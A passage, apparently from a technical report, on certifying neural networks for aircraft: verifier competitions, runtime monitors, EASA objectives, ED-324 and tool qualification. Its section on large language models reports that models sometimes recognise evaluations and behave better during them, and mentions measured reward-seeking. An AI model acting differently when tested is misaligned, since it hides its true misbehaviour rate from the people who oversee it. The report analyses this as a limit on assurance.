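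The Level D evidence comes from reviews and tests. The team tested the network on 30% of its 500 simulated images and on about 50 real ones taken from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled by hand. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the network's box overlapped the true one by more than half. The network found over 99% of the signs in the combined test set, above the required 95%.

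The final score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team retrained the network several times after it scored too low on the simulated test images and used the failures to decide what to change. The statistical bounds in the last section require a test on images that played no part in development. About 200 images would also be too few to support a strong claim, and Dmitriev and colleagues say they meant the real-world test as a demonstration of the method.

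The pass criteria also suit the flight bag better than the other uses. The main score is the share of real signs that the network finds, so false detections do not lower it. Separate robustness tests include images with text that is not on a sign, where the network should report nothing. They also include signs in poor light or visibility, where the network passes if it detects the sign correctly or reports nothing. A network that never reported anything would pass every robustness test. This is reasonable when a pilot is looking out of the window, but an autonomous aircraft that misses a "do not enter" sign in fog may taxi onto an active runway.

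*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem set about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The problem set's creators placed a second network in front of it, which generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then examine both networks together over four inputs instead of thousands. But the resulting proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it would not cover a wet taxiway at sunset if that network never generates one.

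### Monitors during flight

A runtime monitor checks the network during operation and triggers a safe response when it detects a possible problem. The check module in the hybrid ACAS Xu design is an unusually good monitor because it has more information than most. Engineers have established before the flight exactly where the network agrees with the table.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest recording the range of each unit's output on normal images and treating values outside those ranges as a sign of abnormal conditions. Suppose that both inputs to the network with two airspeed sensors stayed between 0.3 and 1.2 in every normal test. If ice blocks a sensor and it reads 0, the monitor can raise an alarm without needing the true speed. But if the sensor sticks at 0.6 while the other reads 1, both values are in range and the monitor raises no alarm. A second monitor that compares the sensors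 would catch this, but engineers would have to anticipate the failure to include one. In a large network, engineers also have to choose which units to watch and how to combine their readings, which Dmitriev and colleagues say needs more work.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA's Agogino, Brat and colleagues treat monitoring as one of several sources of evidence. They describe tools for it, including Copilot and R2U2, along with FRET, which helps engineers write precise requirements. They also want evidence that the network performs as required during development, when training is complete, and after conversion into the program that runs on the aircraft. They wrote the report to inform the FAA and the industry's standards, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

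*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the FAA's final report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assesses verification methods, run-time assurance and contingency management (what an aircraft should do when something fails). It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring, and concludes that safety assurance still needs significant advances before AI systems can take on safety-critical work.

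How useful a monitor is depends on the response it triggers. ACAS Xu can fall back on the table, and the flight bag can show no output and leave the pilot to read the signs. The autonomous version could stop the aircraft, which is safe on an empty taxiway but not in the middle of a runway.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues' yearly competition is the best guide to what verifiers can attempt. In 2026 it tested 13 tools on problems involving networks that ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and added constants) to 138 million, though not every tool solves every problem.

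The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, had 18 problems. Some allow changes to a single pixel and others small changes to the whole image, but each covers only images close to one photograph. Another set of problems has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The ACAS Xu networks are about 10,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet Reluplex took 110 hours to prove the first of the ten properties tested for 41 of them, because that property covers a wide range of situations. The competition now allows an average of about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem.

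Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The competition has two transformer image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their creators made them shallow and narrow for this reason, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verification problems allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a normal image file.

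Partial properties can be useful where no complete specification exists. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. No table of correct answers exists for them, but engineers can require that the estimate moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes, or that it stays within a certain range under given conditions.

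A company that uses such proofs to drop tests has to qualify the verifier, but as a checking tool it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but a report that no violation exists is harder to confirm. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one.

The tool in second place, vibecheck, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Under DO-330, this would matter little at TQL-5, but at TQL-4 the company would need evidence of how the developers built it.

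### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Many verifiers model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but the program on the aircraft rounds. For example, suppose one unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next subtracts 100,000,000. With exact numbers, the output equals the input, so a verifier can prove that an input between 1 and 3 always gives an output of at least 1. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the output is 0, so the program lacks the property even though the proof is valid.

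Real networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, and the errors are usually tiny. These errors matter when an output is very close to the limit set by a property. In earlier competitions, the judges accepted a violation if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another reported a violation of it, and both could count as correct.

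Since 2026, the judges run each reported violation on a fixed version of a standard program, and the input must satisfy the conditions on inputs exactly. If the output satisfies the conditions on outputs only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as proof that another tool is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the judging repeatable but does not settle borderline cases, since a different program may round differently. An aircraft maker could prove each property with a margin larger than any rounding error on the target computer, but it would then need a separate argument for how large those errors can get.

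The verifiers also round numbers. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are right. They proved that the underlying method is sound, as the formal methods supplement to DO-178C requires. An authority would therefore have to decide whether the rounding counts as part of the method or only part of the tool. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, report that it remains sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

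### Large language models

These proofs are far out of reach for a large language model, both because of its size and because a conversation has no table of right answers. OPEN-1B, which is small for such a model, has about 20,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two transformer classifiers in the competition. The competition includes a language task, but its network only classifies sentences and has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

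Developers therefore rely on evaluations, which test how a model behaves. A good evaluation can reveal a trait that ordinary scores would miss, such as the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. However, models sometimes recognise such tests and change their answers.

This undermines an assumption behind every statistical bound in the last section, that the model behaves in tests as it does in operation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. Running a hundred times as many tests will make them more certain of that figure, but it will still be a tenth of the true rate.

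Interpretability methods examine the numerical values inside a model instead of its answers, so they could in principle detect that a model has recognised that it is being tested. To replace tests in a certification argument, they would have to meet the standard in DO-178C's formal methods supplement and never report that an unwanted behaviour is absent when it may be present.

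## What aviation and other standards bodies propose

Regulators and standards committees have to decide how much of the evidence for a neural network should come from its training and how much from tests of the trained network. In their proposals they ask for both, but they don't explain how a company could drop the tests by qualifying its training program. The proposals are good evidence of what experts can agree on but much weaker evidence that the approach works, because few companies have tried to take a network through certification.

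### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They refine the requirements down the left side until they can write code, then test the result against each set of requirements up the right side. In a joint 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean adapted the V into a W for machine learning. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, contains detailed objectives for each part of the W. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual projects.

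The left half of the W runs from the requirements to a tested network, and the right half from that network to a tested program on the aircraft's computer. For a runway detector, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers state what the detector must do and define its operational design domain, such as the distances, weather and light in which it has to work.
2. They collect and label images and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
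3. They choose the architecture, the loss function and the settings, then train the network.
4. They compare versions on the validation set and check the chosen one on the test set.
5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
6. They confirm that the data and the tests covered the whole operational design domain.

If the network fails in step 4, the engineers may correct the data or the settings and train again. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, so the engineers may need a new one. The runway sign team, which used failures on its test images to decide what to change, would have faced this problem.

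### Objectives for the training itself

Most of EASA's objectives for training have the prefix LM, for learning management, and those for converting the network have the prefix IMP, for implementation. These are the ones that bear most directly on training and its tools:

| Objective | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Requirements for training, including the algorithm, loss function, starting weights, settings, hardware and software |
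| LM-03 | A statement of the credit it seeks from the training environment, and qualification to match |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs, and a check of that limit on the test set |
| LM-07 | Evidence that the training process is reproducible |
| LM-09, LM-10 | Results on the test set, and tests against the requirements |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability |
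| LM-12, LM-13 | Tests of the trained network with disturbed inputs and in adverse conditions |
| LM-15 | A description of the final network |
| IMP-04, IMP-06 | Evidence that converting the network has not harmed it |
| IMP-07 | An assessment of the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model |

LM-03, the rule on tool qualification, is one sentence long. EASA suggests no acceptable evidence for it, though it does for most of the other objectives in the table. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret LM-03 to mean that a company should qualify the training environment if it wants to claim that training reliably produces a safe network. They add that the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible. EASA therefore allows qualification in principle but leaves the company to solve the problems that DO-330 raises, such as how to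 write the tool's requirements and test its external libraries.

A company could seek to qualify its training environment only as a verification tool. The software and GPUs that train a network often also run it on the test images. If testers rely on those results, a fault in how the environment runs the network could hide an error. Qualifying the environment for this use should be much easier than qualifying it for training, because engineers can define exactly what a network with fixed weights should output.

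The evidence EASA suggests for LM-07 does not require identical weights, which is what "reproducible" meant for OPEN-1B. EASA wants the company to estimate the bias and variance of its chosen type of network. Bias is the error that remains because a model is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the result changes depending on which examples are used for training. One way to estimate them is to split the data into ten parts and train ten networks, leaving a different part out each time. If every network scores between 96.8% and 97.2% on the part left out of its training, the process is reproducible in a statistical sense, even though their weights all differ.

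LM-11 goes further and covers the effects of changing something in the training recipe. EASA's examples include replaced data points, wrong labels and different random starting weights. The one-weight network shows how more data can reduce the effect of a wrong label. When its only training example had a target of 7 instead of 6, the weight ended at 3.5 instead of 3. With a hundred copies of the example, only one of them mislabeled, the weight would end at 3.005.

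More data of the same kind would not help the network with two airspeed sensors. Engineers analysing its stability would find the danger only if they compared outputs with one sensor blocked. EASA's suggested evidence does not specify which outputs to compare, so a company could analyse stability by comparing average scores and miss the kind of variation that D'Amour and colleagues found with their stress tests.

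LM-04 is the most mathematical objective. EASA gives an example of a bound on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error in operation:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples for which the model can fit every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

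For a VC dimension of d = 1,000, n = 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23. A network that gets 2% of its training examples wrong could then get as many as 25% wrong in operation. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 million examples, and large networks usually have a VC dimension much higher than 1,000.

EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests bounds such as Hoeffding's, which are calculated from a large test set and do not depend on the network's complexity. The company can therefore address an objective that seems to call for a theory of learning with another test of the finished network.

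### Checks on the network and the aircraft's computer

EASA's other LM objectives for the trained network resemble the tests in the case studies. Under LM-12, testers add disturbances such as sensor noise and check the network throughout its operational design domain. Under LM-13, they test it in conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs outside the domain, and on inputs designed to mislead it. EASA considers formal methods promising for this but limited so far to local evaluations, like the certificates described earlier, which cover only inputs close to one image.

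Another objective, LM-16, requires the company to confirm that its tests are complete. Among other things, the tests should cover all pairs of the parameters that define the operational design domain. The runway sign team's six conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, but they contain only 166 pairs of values, such as one kind of weather with one time of day. Each image shows 15 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. This target is practical, but the tests could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

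Once the network has passed, the engineers write the description that LM-15 calls for and hand it over for implementation. Similarly, in the Level D proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues, system engineers give the software team a finished network. EASA expects conventional standards such as DO-178C to cover most of the software work after this handover. Those standards do not yet cover GPUs on board an aircraft, and EASA says new guidance is necessary.

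IMP-04 requires the company to identify every change it makes to the trained network, along with the tools and hardware used, and to validate the effect. For example, engineers may switch to a different number format if the outputs stay within a stated tolerance. If a change affects the network's behaviour or performance, they must send the network back to the learning stage and assess it there. Under IMP-06, they then verify that the finished program has kept the network's required properties.

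IMP-07 deals with differences between computers. If a company tests its runway detector on a GPU and then installs it on a flight computer with a different math library, the company has to identify the differences and assess how they might affect the detector. EASA drops this objective if the company verifies all of the network's properties on the target computer. At ten images a second, that computer could process the 18,400 test cases from the Hoeffding's bound example in about half an hour.

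The exception shows how output verification can remove the need for evidence about a tool. A company that tests everything on the type of computer used in the aircraft does not have to explain how a GPU rounds. Mathematical proofs are harder to use under the exception, because a verifier usually analyses a description of the network, not the program that runs on the aircraft's computer. The exception applies only to IMP-07, so the company still has to show that its training is reproducible and stable.

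### EASA's proposals since Issue 02

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

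In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described a cautious initial proposal that limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation. Developers have to train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. EASA also stressed representative data, independence between data sets, traceable records and monitoring in service. It did not mention qualifying the program that trains the network.

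EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement does not list a new approach to training environments. Reinforcement learning may increase the need for one, because the model's own actions generate much of its data during training, so reviewers cannot inspect those data beforehand as they can a fixed set of labelled images.

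### Trained models as engineering tools

Aviation companies also use trained models as tools, for instance to draft requirements, write code or look for cracks in photographs of aircraft parts. This raises a different question from using a training program to produce a network for an aircraft, and EASA handles it separately. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "AI-based tools" as a work stream alongside the new rules and the concept paper.

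In a September paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that such tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. EASA also says that an organisation relying on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to DO-178C's rule for conventional tools, extended to organisations such as airlines and maintenance companies.

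A language model that writes the source code for the airspeed display needs no qualification if reviewers compare every line with the low-level requirements and testers run the compiled program as usual. If the company wants to skip the code review, the model falls under criterion 1, just as KCG does. For Level A software it would then need TQL-1, but it has no translation rules that a tester could check.

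DO-330's rule on tools that help make other tools would then apply to the program that trained the model. If nobody verified the model, the training program would need TQL-1 as well. A company that tries to qualify a trained model as a tool may therefore still have to answer the same question about training.

Engineering companies want clearer rules for qualifying AI-powered tools. Thales' *Trustworthy AI Engineering* (2026) calls a standardised framework crucial if these tools are to improve the safety of critical systems rather than compromise it.

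EASA's principle for AI-based tools would be hard to apply to training programs. A training program is not an AI-based tool in EASA's sense, because its code consists of ordinary loops and arithmetic. But if the principle did apply, the company would have to verify its output "fully" to avoid qualifying the program. Full verification is possible for a network with 256 possible inputs, and the hybrid ACAS Xu system comes close by keeping the table wherever the proof fails. For a runway detector, testers can check only a sample of inputs. EASA's objectives on data, reproducibility and stability can be understood as supplementing checks that can never be complete.

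### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), describes the gaps in existing standards. The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

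The SAE International and EUROCAE committee described Draft 7 of its standard to the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but only if the network does not adapt after training. It applies only up to Level C, so a company cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B.

The committee says it set this ceiling to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology and to introduce machine learning step by step. EASA has initially set the same ceiling, which Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. These are sensible reasons for waiting, but they do not show that networks are safe enough at Level C and too dangerous at Level B.

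The draft's central unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The training program is not part of it, just as a compiler is not part of the software it compiles. The committee describes its approach to safety as performance-based, with thresholds for how well the constituent must perform and how much error is acceptable. The presentation does not explain how a company would qualify a training program. The committee must know of the idea, since one of its chairs, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, helped write the 2023 proposal to extend the tool criteria to training.

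The first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. As of the presentation that August, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Further reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

ED-324 and EASA's guidance have a lot in common, but they are not independent. Authorities contribute to the ED-324 committee, and EASA plans to draw on the committee's work when deciding what evidence to accept. Daedalean helped develop the W-shaped process while preparing its own product for certification. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

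### The FAA and the first airborne systems

The FAA has begun with individual projects instead of general guidance. When a company proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the company and the FAA agree on how to show compliance and record this in an issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap include keeping existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, starting with low-criticality functions, and initially approving only "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in operation.

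The approved paper for Collins Aerospace's Level D cruise-level function resulted from this process. Collins described the tools and parameter choices it used in training. Describing them takes far less work than qualifying the tools.

Daedalean's traffic detection system is a harder case because the company is seeking approval at Level C. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, PilotEye, the aeroplane version, scans camera images for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes and alerts the pilot. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were working on it together and had completed two of four planned audits.

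The expected date of approval has moved several times. Daedalean originally planned for 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN gave the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The delays suggest that the objectives are demanding even for a company that helped to shape them, but delays are common in aviation and do not show that the method is failing.

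Daedalean's early plans also included an upgrade to Level B by 2024, so that a network could control the aircraft in an emergency landing. Neither Draft 7 of ED-324 nor EASA's initial policy would allow that. In July 2026, Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that the FAA and EASA were still developing their guidance and that commercial aviation was using AI for decision support.

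### Tool confidence in road vehicles

Carmakers work under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. It classifies tools by whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and by how confident the company can be of preventing or catching such a malfunction.

| Could a malfunction introduce or miss an error? | Confidence in preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level |
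|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, and TCL3 is the most demanding level, the reverse of aviation's TQL numbering. At TCL2 and TCL3, a company can cite the tool's record in use, assess its development process, validate it, or show that its developers followed a safety standard. The choice depends on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle's system would be.

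A program that trains a pedestrian detector could introduce an error into it. If later tests are very likely to catch the effects of a malfunction, ISO 26262 puts the program at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1). If the carmaker drops those tests, the program may move to TCL3. As in aviation, developers can check a tool's output instead of the tool itself, but ISO 26262 also grades how good the later checks are.

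The automotive scheme has the same limitation. It concerns malfunctions, and a training program that correctly fits a poor data set has not malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, therefore covers data and the verification of AI systems separately from confidence in AI development frameworks and tools.

ISO 22440, a more general document still in draft, covers functional safety and AI systems. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mention its appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides present the appendix as part of the near future of AI-based tooling, which suggests that it deals more with trained models used as tools than with training as a way to make a product.

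### Objections to the aviation proposals

Experts disagree about how much new guidance machine learning needs. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center argue in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that standards such as DO-178C are insufficient, because AI development starts from data instead of requirements. The FAA, by contrast, prefers existing methods, and Dmitriev and colleagues found that a project can meet the Level D objectives with standard techniques. But that finding depends on how little Level D requires, so it is a weak argument against new guidance for Level C.

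Redundancy is another point of disagreement. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the level of a machine learning component just because it is part of a larger system. The runway sign team's Level C design, which combines two Level D networks, might therefore not be acceptable in Europe.

The team could reply that its design may well be safer than a single network with more paperwork, especially since some Level C objectives are so hard for any network to meet. EASA's caution is also well founded, because two networks trained on similar images may both miss a sign in the same fog.

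The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. If regulators applied that second standard strictly, they would rule out most neural networks.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. EASA therefore tries to limit the uncertainty instead of removing it. Because engineers cannot trace an output to a line of requirements, they use the operational design domain to show that the output occurred under conditions for which they had tested the network.

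This substitute does not explain why the network gave a particular answer, so it does not meet the pilots' demand. Engineers do not need to understand the weights when they can check a network against a table, as in the hybrid ACAS Xu system, but the pilots' objection is much harder to answer for a runway detector.
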